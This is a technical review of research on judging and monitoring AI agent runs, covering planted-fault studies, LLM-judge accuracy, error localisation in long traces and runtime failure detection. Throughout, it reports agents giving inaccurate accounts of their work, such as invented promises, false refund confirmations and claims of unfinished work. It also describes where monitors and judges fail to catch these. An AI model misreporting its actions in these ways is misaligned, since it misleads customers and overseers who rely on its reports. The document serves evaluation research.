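Checking the tool results for each flight number would have caught HAT385, a flight Mistral offered to a customer without having searched for flights. It would not have caught Kimi's wrong departure time, because the flight was real. A program that looked for "5:00 PM" in the tool results would have flagged that error, but it would also have flagged a correct "11:00 PM" unless it could convert between time formats.

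If a program can check a rule, it is usually better to run the check before the action than afterwards. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found 32 validation checks built into the shop's tools and only 18 in the airline's, although the airline's policy is more complicated. The airline's policy includes a warning to the agent that the booking system doesn't check whether a cancellation is allowed. Building that rule into the tool would prevent the forbidden cancellation, whereas a check afterwards would only record it. A check in the tool would not help with the "Gold member" summary, because the transfer was a valid call and the false statement was in its text.

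## What judges detect when faults are planted in correct runs

Cao and colleagues reviewed only the runs that their judge had flagged, so they could not tell how many faults it had missed. Measuring that requires knowing in advance where the faults are, so *trajectory-judge* plants them. The study takes 100 correct runs from a simulated support desk and adds 300 faulty copies, each with one fault of a known type at a known step.

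### One fault in each copy

The support desk handles refund requests. Its written procedure tells the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the item's refund policy and check eligibility. If the customer is eligible, the agent must refund exactly the authorised amount. Otherwise, it must pass the case to a person. The agent's reply may claim only what the tool results support. A fixed script follows this procedure to produce the correct runs, with no language model involved.

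To plant a fault, a program changes one step and replays the calls, so every tool result really comes from the simulated desk. The refund tool does not verify eligibility, so an agent that skips the eligibility check can still issue the right refund and send the same reply as an agent that did everything properly.

The study's two main judges, a reply-only judge and a step judge, both use Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model that runs on a single workstation. The table gives each judge's recall and then its paired discrimination.

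| Planted fault (50 copies each) | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34%, 0.00 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for a made-up product | No | 34%, 0.00 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74%, 0.00 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No | 76%, 0.00 | 100%, +1.00 |
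| Stops early and promises to get back to the customer | Yes | 100%, +0.66 | 96%, +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50%, +0.16 | 18%, +0.18 |
| *Correct runs flagged* | | 33% | 0% |

### Why recall misleads

Paired discrimination compares each faulty copy with the correct run it came from. Among *n* such pairs, let *n*₁ be the number in which the judge flags only the faulty copy and *n*₂ the number in which it flags only the original. Then

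paired discrimination = (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/*n*

Pairs in which the judge flags both runs or neither add nothing to the score. For the invented promises, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 faulty copies, but it also flagged 17 of the 50 originals. It flagged only the copy in ten pairs and only the original in two, so its paired discrimination was (10 − 2)/50 = 0.16. (The paired figures in the table cover 251 copies, because the originals of the other 49 were not among the 100 runs that the judges read.)

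Four of the faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge gets identical text for the faulty copy and the original, and its paired discrimination is zero. Its recall of 34% to 76% on those faults reflects only how often it flags correct replies. It flagged 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, ten of the 16 in which the customer had already received one, and none of the other 50. Skipped checks and wrong amounts can only occur where a refund is due, so the program planted them in runs that this judge often flagged even without a fault.

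Recall was also unstable. On those four faults, it fell to between 20% and 26% when the test was repeated with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model. Paired discrimination was still zero.

The reply-only judge's flag rates overstate how well it detects faults, even when the faults are sorted by seriousness. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that didn't, but 55 of its 105 flags on the serious faults were on copies with an unchanged reply, where it could not see the fault. The paired figures are only +0.39 for the serious faults and +0.05 for the others.

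A judge can have high recall and still be useless as an alarm. The third judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was a smaller model with the step judge's instructions. It flagged 297 of the 300 faulty copies, a recall of 99%, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs. Its paired discrimination was −0.01, which means it did not distinguish faulty copies from correct runs.

### Promises that the step judge accepted

The step judge caught all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms. It was weaker on faults in the reply itself, where the program used four invented promises. The judge flagged the promise of an apology voucher all eight times it appeared, but caught only one of the 42 copies of the other three, which concerned a replacement, a cancelled subscription and a courier. The score of +0.18 therefore depends heavily on how often the voucher came up, and four different promises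 might have given a very different result.

In one case, the reply told the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.92. Its prompt included the rule against unsupported claims. The judge rarely overlooked the reply entirely. Of its 41 explanations for cases where it missed an invented promise, 39 discuss the reply and at least 11 mention the promise and accept it.

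A program that checked eight rules also missed the invented promises, because none of its rules covered the text of the reply. It caught every fault of four other types but missed the repeated order look-ups. A ninth rule requiring the script's exact sequence of calls would have caught the look-ups. However, when a language model ran the desk, that rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight had passed, mostly because the agent had handed a case to a person more than once.

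### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

The two 14B judges are given different input and are meant to look for different things. To separate these effects, the study tested all four combinations of input and target with the newer software, this time including the original of every faulty copy.

| Judge sees | Judge's instructions | Correct runs flagged | Reply unchanged | Early stop | Invented promise |
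|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.78 | +0.14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.80 | +0.18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.94 | +0.26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.18 |

A judge needs to see the steps to detect a fault that doesn't change the reply, whatever its instructions. When it can see them, the instructions matter only for the milder faults. A judge that saw everything but was told to assess only the reply still caught all 100 refunds where the agent skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount. It caught 32 of the 50 requests for a made-up product's policy and only six of the 50 repeated look-ups. It seems to have rejected replies over mistakes with money but accepted harmless extra steps.

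None of the four combinations did well on invented promises. The gap between +0.18 and +0.26 is within the noise.

### What happens when faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in the study are faulty, a far higher share than most companies would see. If π is the share of runs with a fault, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The reply-only judge has a recall of 0.61 across all six faults and a false-alarm rate of 0.33. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision would be 0.09. In 1,000 runs, it would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty ones and more than 300 of the 950 sound ones.

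The step judge's recall is 0.86, and it flagged none of the 100 correct runs. If it never raised false alarms, its precision would be 1.00, but 100 runs are too few to establish that. A judge that wrongly flagged 3.6% of correct runs would still have about a 2.5% chance of flagging none of 100, so 3.6% is the top of the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate. At that rate, precision would be about 0.55. To be similarly confident that precision is at least 0.90, the study would have needed about 740 correct runs without a false alarm.

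The recall of 0.86 also depends on all six faults being equally common. This judge usually misses invented promises, so its recall would be lower for an agent whose faults were mostly of that kind.

### The same test on medical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the method to agents that look up patients' records and place orders. It made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, with errors such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Six open-weight models judged them.

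Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and had a paired discrimination of about zero. For errors that leave the answer unchanged, adding the agent's tool calls raised paired discrimination to between 0.46 and 0.49, and adding the record system's responses raised it to 0.81. For example, a judge that sees an order for magnesium can't tell whether the patient needed it without the laboratory result.

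Instructions made less difference here, changing the score by at most 0.10 when the evidence was the same. This doesn't contradict the support-desk result, because no judge here was told to assess only the answer. Even the simplest instruction asked whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely.

The hardest errors to catch were misreported values, where the agent's reasoning or answer gives a figure that contradicts the patient's record. With the full trajectory, paired discrimination was 0.75 over all errors but 0.45 for misreported values. Hiding the agent's reasoning raised the score for this type by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning can repeat the wrong figure. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts in which a judge called a faulty run safe. In nine, the judge acknowledged that the value contradicted the record but didn't treat this as a reason to fail the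 run.

If 5% of runs were faulty, 63% of the strongest judge's flags would be correct. If 1% were faulty, only 25% would be. The judge with the best discrimination isn't necessarily the best choice when faults are rare. gpt-oss 20B had a lower discrimination score (0.69, compared with 0.81), but it flagged only about 1% of correct runs. Its rounded rates imply that roughly 79% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only one or two false alarms.

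Special training did not guarantee a better judge either. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. A program that checks rules caught 71% of the errors, the judges' majority verdict caught 87%, and the two combined caught 97%. The program's false-alarm rate is unknown because Ghafouri used the program to select the correct runs.

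### Judging agents on phones

Ordinary runs can contain several faults at once, or faults of a kind that nobody thought to plant. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs of four agents operating 59 Android apps. Two to four people labelled each run as a success or a failure and settled disagreements by discussion. A total of 492 runs succeeded.

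The study adapted five existing methods for judging such runs and added a simple one of its own. It tested each method with five models: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | What the judge reads | Accuracy across the five models | Tokens per run (GPT-5 mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and a list of what is on the screen | 76.4% to 83.8% | 2,600 |
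| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against subgoals that a model has written | 78.1% to 83.7% | 18,800 |
| AndroidArena | Text record of actions and screen contents | 79.0% to 88.2% | 8,500 |
| SPA-Bench | Every screenshot, with taps marked | 80.1% to 90.6% | 21,900 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen contents and a summary of the steps | 82.8% to 89.3% | 3,700 |
| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 small screenshots | 84.9% to 90.9% | 3,500 |

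The simple baseline was clearly more accurate in 15 of its 25 comparisons with the other methods and clearly less accurate in none. With GPT-5 mini, SPA-Bench was about as accurate as the baseline but used six times as many tokens. Giving the baseline only the last screenshot lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 90.8% to 83.8%, so the earlier screens contain evidence missing from the last one.

An accuracy of about 91% is impressive, given that pairs of human annotators initially agreed on 88.4% of the labels. But if the agent were reliable, many of the flagged runs would still be false alarms. The published figures imply that the baseline with Gemini flagged 85% of failed runs and 4% of successful ones. At those rates, if only 5% of runs failed, about 45% of its flags would be false alarms.

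Wang and colleagues then looked for runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5 mini there were 48, and in 30 of them the judges rejected a success. With Qwen there were 78, and in 71 of them the judges accepted a failure. Only 22 runs appeared in both groups, so most of these errors depended on the model, and rewriting the prompt may not fix them.

GPT-5 mini often relied too much on the last screen. In one run, the agent created the folder the user wanted and then moved to another screen, and the judges concluded that it had failed. They also rejected runs whose result never appeared in a screenshot, such as songs added to a queue that the agent didn't open.

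Qwen more often missed part of the request. Its judges accepted a run in which the agent had opened a parking lot on the map, although the user had asked for the nearest one. Missed conditions like this and half-finished tasks accounted for 27 errors each. Both models also accepted screens that only looked like the right result.

Such errors matter when a judge supplies the reward for training. Wang and colleagues trained the same small phone agent with several sources of reward. The agent completed at most 54.6% of easy tasks when the reward came from a program that checked the phone's state, 45.4% when it came from GPT-5 mini as judge and 39.9% when it came from Qwen. The program also did the final scoring, which gave the agent trained with it an advantage.

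### Why the results conflict

Judges look much weaker at detecting false success than these results suggest. None of Advani's reached an AUROC of 0.65, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found poor results even with recent models. Four judges read the policy and the full conversation for 1,240 retail and airline runs from τ-bench. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed runs and rejected 19% of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of the failed runs but rejected 79% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting about a quarter of the failed runs and rejecting about a quarter of the successful ones.

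The table shows the share of faulty runs that each judge flagged minus the share of sound runs it flagged. The first two rows compare copies with their originals, and the other two compare separate runs.

| Study | Runs | Judge's evidence | Difference in flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *trajectory-judge*, step judge | Planted faults, support desk | Full trajectory, written procedure | 0.83 |
| Ghafouri, average of six judges | Planted faults, medical records | Full trajectory | 0.75 |
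| Wang and colleagues, simple baseline | Ordinary runs, phone apps | Actions, screenshots | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Li, four judges | Ordinary runs, shop and airline | Full conversation, policy | 0.14 to 0.47 |

The support desk's correct runs all come from one script, so even a small departure stands out. The study also had Qwen2.5 14B run the desk itself for 60 requests, and 13 of those runs were faulty. The step judge flagged six of the 13, but 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had planted. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. Those runs closely resemble Advani's false successes. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs but also 18 of the 47 sound runs, whereas the step judge flagged four of the sound runs. With so few faulty runs, the study doesn't clearly show that the step judge was better at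 telling real faults from sound runs.

Artificial faults can't fully explain why the judges did well, because they also did well on ordinary phone runs. With the simple baseline, GPT-5 mini accepted about 14% of the failed phone runs, far below its 57% on τ-bench. The tasks and labels differ, but one likely reason is that a screenshot often shows the end state, while a customer-service transcript may not.

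**Written rules.** The support-desk procedure has eight short rules, which the study also used to decide what counted as a fault. In τ-bench, the label depends on the final database, while Li's judges also had to consider whether the agent followed the policy. That policy forbids sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Breaches of this rule made up most of the violations that AgentPex found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs, and GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful runs. Some of GPT-6 Sol's apparent false alarms therefore correctly identify breaches of a rule that the benchmark doesn't check. The apparent false alarms also reversed the ranking of two agents on the shop tasks, where GPT-4o did 9 percentage points worse than Claude but was 17.8 points ahead according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts.

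The correct support-desk runs are short, with six steps and no further conversation with the customer. The false successes Advani reports on AppWorld took several times as many calls. A longer run gives a judge more to check and more chances to miss a fault.

In 75 of the faulty copies, the agent refunded the full price when a restocking fee applied, but its reply still stated the lower, correct amount. The step judge could have noticed this mismatch without checking the procedure. A real agent would be unlikely to produce it, and when Qwen ran the desk, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded. But the mismatch explains only part of the result, because the step judge also caught the 125 copies with unchanged replies that did not contain it.

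Giving a judge the policy does not reliably fix its errors on ordinary runs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined 11 τ²-bench runs in which the agent changed a record against the policy. The main judge passed at least ten of them, with or without the policy. A stronger model passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. The main judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2% of runs.

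A simple program caught all 11, but it had the unfair advantage of the benchmark's answer key. It used the key to learn whether the task called for any change, then checked whether the agent had made one. A company would seldom have that answer for a live request.

The studies report different scores, but in each one the judges were poor at checking what an agent claims. Advani's judges often accepted agents' reports of work they had not completed. The step judge accepted most of the invented promises, and misreported values were the hardest errors for Ghafouri's judges. In the last two cases, the judge had the tool results it needed to question the claim. A separate check that compares each statement in the reply with the tool results might do better, but *trajectory-judge* did not test one.

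### What more votes can fix

Asking the same judge several times helps only if its mistakes vary. *trajectory-judge* ran the step judge three times on each run, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. This raised the time per run from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds and brought no measurable gain. Of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, 32 received no votes. Flagging a run after one vote instead of two raised recall on these promises from 16% to 36%. It also doubled the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, which would cut precision from 0.82 to 0.70 if 5% of runs were faulty.

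Different models can share mistakes too. The best of Ghafouri's six judges scored 0.81 on paired discrimination, and combining all six raised this only to about 0.85. *GAUGE* (2026), which tests whether judges can identify the better of two agents, found a similar result on pairs of nearly equal agents. The average of four judges chose the wrong agent in 27 of 87 pairs, as many as the best judge alone.

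Voting worked better in Li's customer-service runs, where the judges made opposite mistakes. Counting a run as successful only if at least three of the four judges accepted it brought the measured gap between the two agents to within 2.7 points of the true gap for the airline and 0.5 points for the shop. But when ties also counted as successes, the measured gap for the shop was 8.3 points too large.

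Requiring more votes for a run to pass lets fewer failed runs through but rejects more successful ones. In the phone study, Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of all six methods using GPT-5 mini. When a run needed three votes to pass, 90.0% of the accepted runs had succeeded, and the judges rejected 6.7% of the successful runs. When it needed five, 95.1% of the accepted runs had succeeded, but the judges rejected about a third of the successful runs.

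## Finding the error in a long trace

A developer who knows that a run failed still has to find the step to fix, which may lie hundreds of thousands of tokens before the end of the trace. A long trace usually contains several errors, some of them harmless and others caused by earlier errors. The judges in the planted-fault studies had the easier task of giving a verdict on a fairly short run with a single fault.

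### 841 errors in 148 traces

Deshpande and colleagues built TRAIL to test whether language models can find the errors in complete traces. Of the 148 traces, 117 show an agent answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark by managing a second agent that searches the web. The other 31 show a single agent fixing bugs from SWE-bench Lite. To provoke more errors, the researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra instructions, such as limits on output length, so the mix of errors may not match the mix in ordinary use.

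The annotators marked 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans and recorded the category, evidence and impact of each error. The categories, more than 20 in all, fall into three groups.

| Group | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented facts or tool results, poor searches, misread results, wrong tool, misunderstood task, bad formatting, ignored instructions |
| System execution | Wrong tool descriptions, missing keys or permissions, rate limits, failed log-ins, service errors, missing resources, exhausted memory, timeouts |
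| Planning and coordination | Lost context, repeated tool calls, drifting from the goal, badly divided work |

The invented refund run would have errors in all three groups: the timeouts under system execution, the repeated calls under planning, and the false confirmation under reasoning.

Bad formatting and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors, and annotators rated about 44% of these errors as low impact. System execution errors were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues point out that they are often harder to recover from. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of how badly a run went.

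Labeling one trace took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours per trace, or about 275 hours for the whole collection. Reviewers changed between 5% and 6% of the spans they checked, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement. But a reviewer who starts from someone else's labels is less likely to disagree than one who labels the trace from scratch.

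### Reading one span at a time

TRAIL's strictest measure, joint accuracy, requires a judge to name both the right span and the right category. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, define it as a share of the errors that the judge reports. If *P* is the set of span-and-category pairs that the judge reports and *H* the set that people marked, then

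joint accuracy = |*P* ∩ *H*| / |*P*|

Missed errors don't lower this score. If a trace contains ten errors and a judge reports two, getting one of them entirely right, the judge scores 50%.

In TRAIL, released in May 2025, each model read a whole trace in one call. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a joint accuracy of 18.3% on GAIA traces and 5.0% on SWE-bench traces. Three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench set because its traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens.

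A year later, Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, tested a framework that splits the trace. It checks whether the model reasoned soundly and followed instructions in each call, and whether each tool call achieved its purpose. It also checks all of an agent's steps together for repeated calls, gaps in the search and departures from the plan. A language model then translates the results into TRAIL's categories.

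| Judge | GAIA: right span | GAIA: joint accuracy | SWE-bench: right span | SWE-bench: joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, split trace | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

A stronger model can't explain the improvement, because GPT-5.4 did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro when it read the whole trace in one call. GPT-5.4 also ran out of context on 22.6% of the SWE-bench traces, while the framework processed all of them. But the framework split the trace, asked separate questions about each span, added the checks across steps and made many more model calls, and the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

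Some of the gain may also come from avoiding mistakes in copying span identifiers. People marked errors in 39% of the GAIA spans and 19% of the SWE-bench spans, so a judge picking spans at random should name a faulty one about that often. GPT-5.4 did worse than that when it read whole traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never named the right span on SWE-bench, although it was fairly good at recognising which kinds of error the traces contained. These models may have recognised the error but copied the wrong 16-character identifier from a very long file. A program that submits one span at a time already has the identifier, so the model doesn't need to copy it.

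The gap is much smaller on a measure that ignores location and does penalise missed errors. This is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.4's F1, averaged over the categories, rose from 0.434 to 0.547 on GAIA and from 0.504 to 0.698 on SWE-bench. These gains are useful but much smaller than the fortyfold rise in joint accuracy on SWE-bench.

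These results also help explain why telling Advani's judges to go through a run turn by turn made little difference. Those judges still had to read the whole run in one prompt, whereas the framework gives the model a short piece of the trace and a narrow question.

Some errors, however, are visible only across several steps. In one GAIA run, an agent failed to find two airflow figures it needed from a YouTube video and made up an answer. The checks on single spans caught a malformed tool call but missed the poor search and the repeated failing calls, which the checks across steps caught. Both kinds of check caught the invented answer. The agent's final message received a low score for its reasoning, but the written explanation for that message described the invented figures as correct.

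Another problem is combining the verdicts on dozens of spans into one verdict on the run. By default, the framework fails a run if any span fails. If a check wrongly failed 2% of sound spans, each independently, a sound run with 33 spans would have a 49% chance of failing. Madvil and colleagues recognise that minor errors shouldn't count this much and suggest weighting errors by severity.

TRAIL's labels also limit how high any judge can score, since even a judge that understood a run perfectly could lose points. In one trace, an agent repeatedly sent a bad argument to the tool for scrolling down a page. The annotators sometimes marked the error on the model call that produced the argument and sometimes on the tool call that received it. In another, the agent skipped a planned search, and the annotators gave the same span two labels for it, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance".

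### Three ways to name a failure

TRAIL's long list suits a developer who wants to see every fault. MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, instead describes how multi-agent systems fail. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the one step at which a failed run became unrecoverable.

| Scheme | What gets a label | Categories | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | Every error, at its span | More than 20 | Debugging individual steps |
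| MAST | Failure patterns in a multi-agent run | 14, covering design, coordination and verification | Comparing how agent systems fail |
| AgentRx | The first failure from which the agent doesn't recover | 9 causes | Choosing where to start debugging a failed run |

MAST suits questions about whether agents share information or check each other's work. Unlike AgentRx, it has no category for a service that is down or a safety filter that blocks the agent. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 of MAST's runs, 7.6% received a label with no counterpart in MAST. Nobody had marked the correct labels for those runs, so the result shows a difference in coverage but doesn't establish that AgentRx's labels were right.

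AgentRx's nine causes of failure include misreading a tool's result, inventing information, departing from the plan and not having enough information from the user. Of the 170 failed runs in its collection, 39 come from τ-bench's shop tasks and 42 from Flash, a Microsoft system that works through troubleshooting guides for cloud services. Another 44 come from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, and 45 from earlier collections.

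The annotators first marked every failure in a run and then chose the critical one. This second step matters most in Magentic-One, where they found 295 failures in 44 runs. When three people labelled the same 30 runs independently, their agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Reading all 170 runs took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes each.

The most common cause of failure varied by system. A third of the shop failures came from missing information about what the customer wanted, while misread tool results were the most common cause in Flash and Magentic-One. A fix that works for one system may do little for another.

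### Checking the rules before judging the run

AgentRx gives its judge a list of broken rules along with the trace. It works in four stages:

1. A program converts the trace into a common format.
2. A language model writes rules from the tool descriptions and, if there is one, the company's policy. It can add rules at each step, based on what has happened so far.
3. The system checks each step against every rule that applies to it. Ordinary code checks rules about fields and numbers, and a language model checks those that depend on meaning.
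4. A judge reads the trace, the violations and a checklist of the nine causes, then names the critical step and its cause.

Each rule has a guard, which determines whether the rule applies, and an assertion, which has to hold if it does. Write *G*(*k*) = 1 if the guard applies at step *k*, and *A*(*k*) = 1 if the assertion holds. Step *k* goes into the log of violations when

*G*(*k*) = 1 and *A*(*k*) = 0

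A rule for the refund agent could check, whenever the agent writes to the customer, that any refund it reports as complete matches a successful payment call. The system would skip this rule at the four payment calls and record a violation at the final message, with the three timeouts and the server error as evidence. In one of the study's own examples, a shop agent says that 11 T-shirt options are available, and a rule checks this by counting the options in the tool's result.

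The judge, GPT-5, doesn't have to follow the log, because a broken rule isn't always the reason a run failed. The table shows how often GPT-5 identified the correct critical step.

| Runs | Judge alone | With violations and checklist | Best result reported for AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop (39) | 29.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Flash (42) | 80.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
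| Earlier collections (45) | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over a method from an earlier study, Who&When, which they adapted to the new runs. That method found the critical step in only 18.8% of the shop runs. AgentRx's best results were on average only about 19% higher than those of the same judge without the log and checklist. The best setting also differed between systems. On Flash, the judge did best with the checklist but without the log of violations, so the rules added nothing there.

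The clearest gain is on the shop runs, which have a written policy to draw rules from, but it is only five more correct answers out of 39. Flash looks easy mainly because a typical run has three steps, so a guess would often be right.

The violations can also mislead the judge. In a Magentic-One run, the agent built its plan as if it had downloaded a PDF, but it hadn't. The judge instead blamed a later symptom, a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51. In the shop runs, the judge never identified missing information from the user as the cause, with or without the violations, although this was the most common cause. Its rules came from the tools, the policy and the steps in the trace, which may make it hard to notice information that the user never gave.

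The judge alone cost about 5 cents per run. A version of AgentRx that writes all its rules at once cost 18 cents, and writing the rules accounted for most of the difference. The traces were fairly short, averaging between 5,000 and 16,500 tokens. AgentRx starts from runs that are known to have failed, so it can't replace the checks that find false or corrupt successes.

### An oddity, an error and a failure

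A list of faults doesn't show which ones affected the result. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people often call errors. An anomaly is something odd-looking in the trace, such as a repeated call, that didn't affect the result. An error is a wrong step that helped cause a bad result. A failure is the bad result itself.

In the refund run, the repeated payment calls are an anomaly, because making fewer of them would not have produced a refund. The unavailable payment service is an error that caused one failure, the missing refund. The false confirmation is a separate error, and it caused a second failure by misinforming the customer. A developer who only stopped the retries would fix neither failure.

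Yang and colleagues draw these relations as a causal error graph. The graph links each error to the step where it occurred and shows whether it caused another error, made one worse or contributed directly to a failure. Their collection has graphs for 100 failed runs in web research, customer service and coding. The graphs contain 253 anomalies and 391 errors, but only 130 of the errors are root causes. A tool that reported every anomaly and error would give a developer about five items to read for each root cause.

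Only 13 of the 391 errors got a high "repair value", meaning that correcting that error alone would probably have prevented the failure. The researchers chose the weights in the formula for this value, so the exact number matters little. The result still suggests that fixing the one critical step AgentRx identifies will often not be enough.

Claude Code drafted the graphs, another system reviewed them, and Claude Code and Codex then revised them until neither had any objections. Eight experts made their own graphs of the same runs, and the two sets had a similarity score of 71.5 out of 100. The agents didn't know how the benchmarks had scored the runs, and in some cases they agreed on a graph with no failure in it, although every run had failed. Two strong models can therefore miss the same failure even after criticising each other's work.

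Building such a graph is hard for current tools. The best system, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, scored 51.6 out of 100 when similar descriptions counted as matches and 20.5 when the structure had to match exactly. Claude Code, with the same model and a trace already divided into steps, scored 49.6 and 19.3. Claude Opus 4.7 also helped make the reference graphs, which may have raised both systems' scores.

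A diagnosis is worth making if it helps the agent do better. Yang and colleagues had an agent retry each failed task with either a hint based on the graph or a general note to try again.

| Hint | Customer service (36 tasks) | Web research (29) | Coding (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.8% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| What the failure was | 91.7% | 10.3% | 17.1% |
| Which errors caused it | 80.6% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
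| Only the errors most worth fixing | 83.3% | 17.2% | 8.6% |

Most of the customer-service tasks succeeded on a second attempt without any diagnosis. Naming the failure helped with five more, while listing its causes helped with only one more. In web research, listing the causes was more useful, but the gain was only three tasks. The samples are too small to show which kind of hint is best, but the results suggest trying a plain retry before a detailed diagnosis, provided the first attempt did nothing irreversible.

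### Before, during and after a run

Developers would rather catch a failure before it does harm, but less evidence exists at that point. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what detectors can find at three points in time.

| Time | Evidence | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The agent's task and its list of tools | Which tools doesn't it need? | F1 of 0.695 for an LLM judge, 0.601 for flagging every tool |
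| During | The first part of the trace | Will the run fail? | Average AUROC of up to 0.818 on coding runs and 0.645 on customer-service runs |
| After | The whole trace | Which step was the decisive mistake? | The newest models name it in 45% to 50% of failed runs |

A check before the run can find permissions that the agent doesn't need, which limits the damage a later mistake could do, but it can't predict whether the agent will make one. On some of the data, the judge's advantage over flagging everything is smaller than it looks. In one of the six sources, the necessary tool always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged every tool except the first got a perfect score without using the tools' names.

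**During the run**, a monitor might not match the promising coding result. Zhao and colleagues tested detectors on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each run. A quarter of a 40-step run is 10 steps, and a quarter of an 80-step run is 20, so the size of the extract reveals the length of the whole run. Failed coding runs tended to be shorter, and a detector that used only the size of the extract reached an AUROC of 0.794 after a quarter of the run. Information about how the steps depended on each other added nothing measurable. A real monitor couldn't use the run's length as a clue, because the length isn't known until the run ends.

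Trace length was a weak predictor of how the customer-service runs would end, and no detector reached an AUROC of 0.70 on them at any point, even with the complete trace. Rules that check for a specific fault, such as a repeated call or a forbidden action, can still work during a run because they don't have to predict its outcome.

Judges had to find the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs from Who&When. GPT-5.5 did best of the 11 judges in the main comparison and was right 45.2% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. A random guess would be right 11.9% of the time. The judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

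Some of the misses may also reflect disagreement about which error to look for. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which the agent recovered from the marked mistake by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the agent invented a file path. A judge that chose this later step would have been marked wrong, even though it had found the error that made the run unrecoverable.

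### Sending only some runs to people

At 22 minutes per run, a company with 10,000 agent runs a day would need about 3,700 hours a day to read them all, so it has to choose which ones people see. A program can do a first round of selection with little compute, using four signals it calculates from each trace.

| Signal | Example of a rule | What the program needs | Sound runs it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
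| Duration | Slower than 95% of runs of the same kind | Start and end times | Large jobs, slow services |
| Cost | More than 1.8 times the typical cost | Token counts and prices | Unusually hard tasks |
| Tool errors | The last call to any tool ended in an error | Error status | Outages that the agent reported honestly |
| Loops | The same call and result occur twice | Arguments and results | Polling, sensible retries |

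The first three rules work with the fields that tracing software normally stores. The loop rule needs the opt-in fields, which hold the text of each call and result. A program could instead store a fingerprint of each and compare the fingerprints to find exact repeats.

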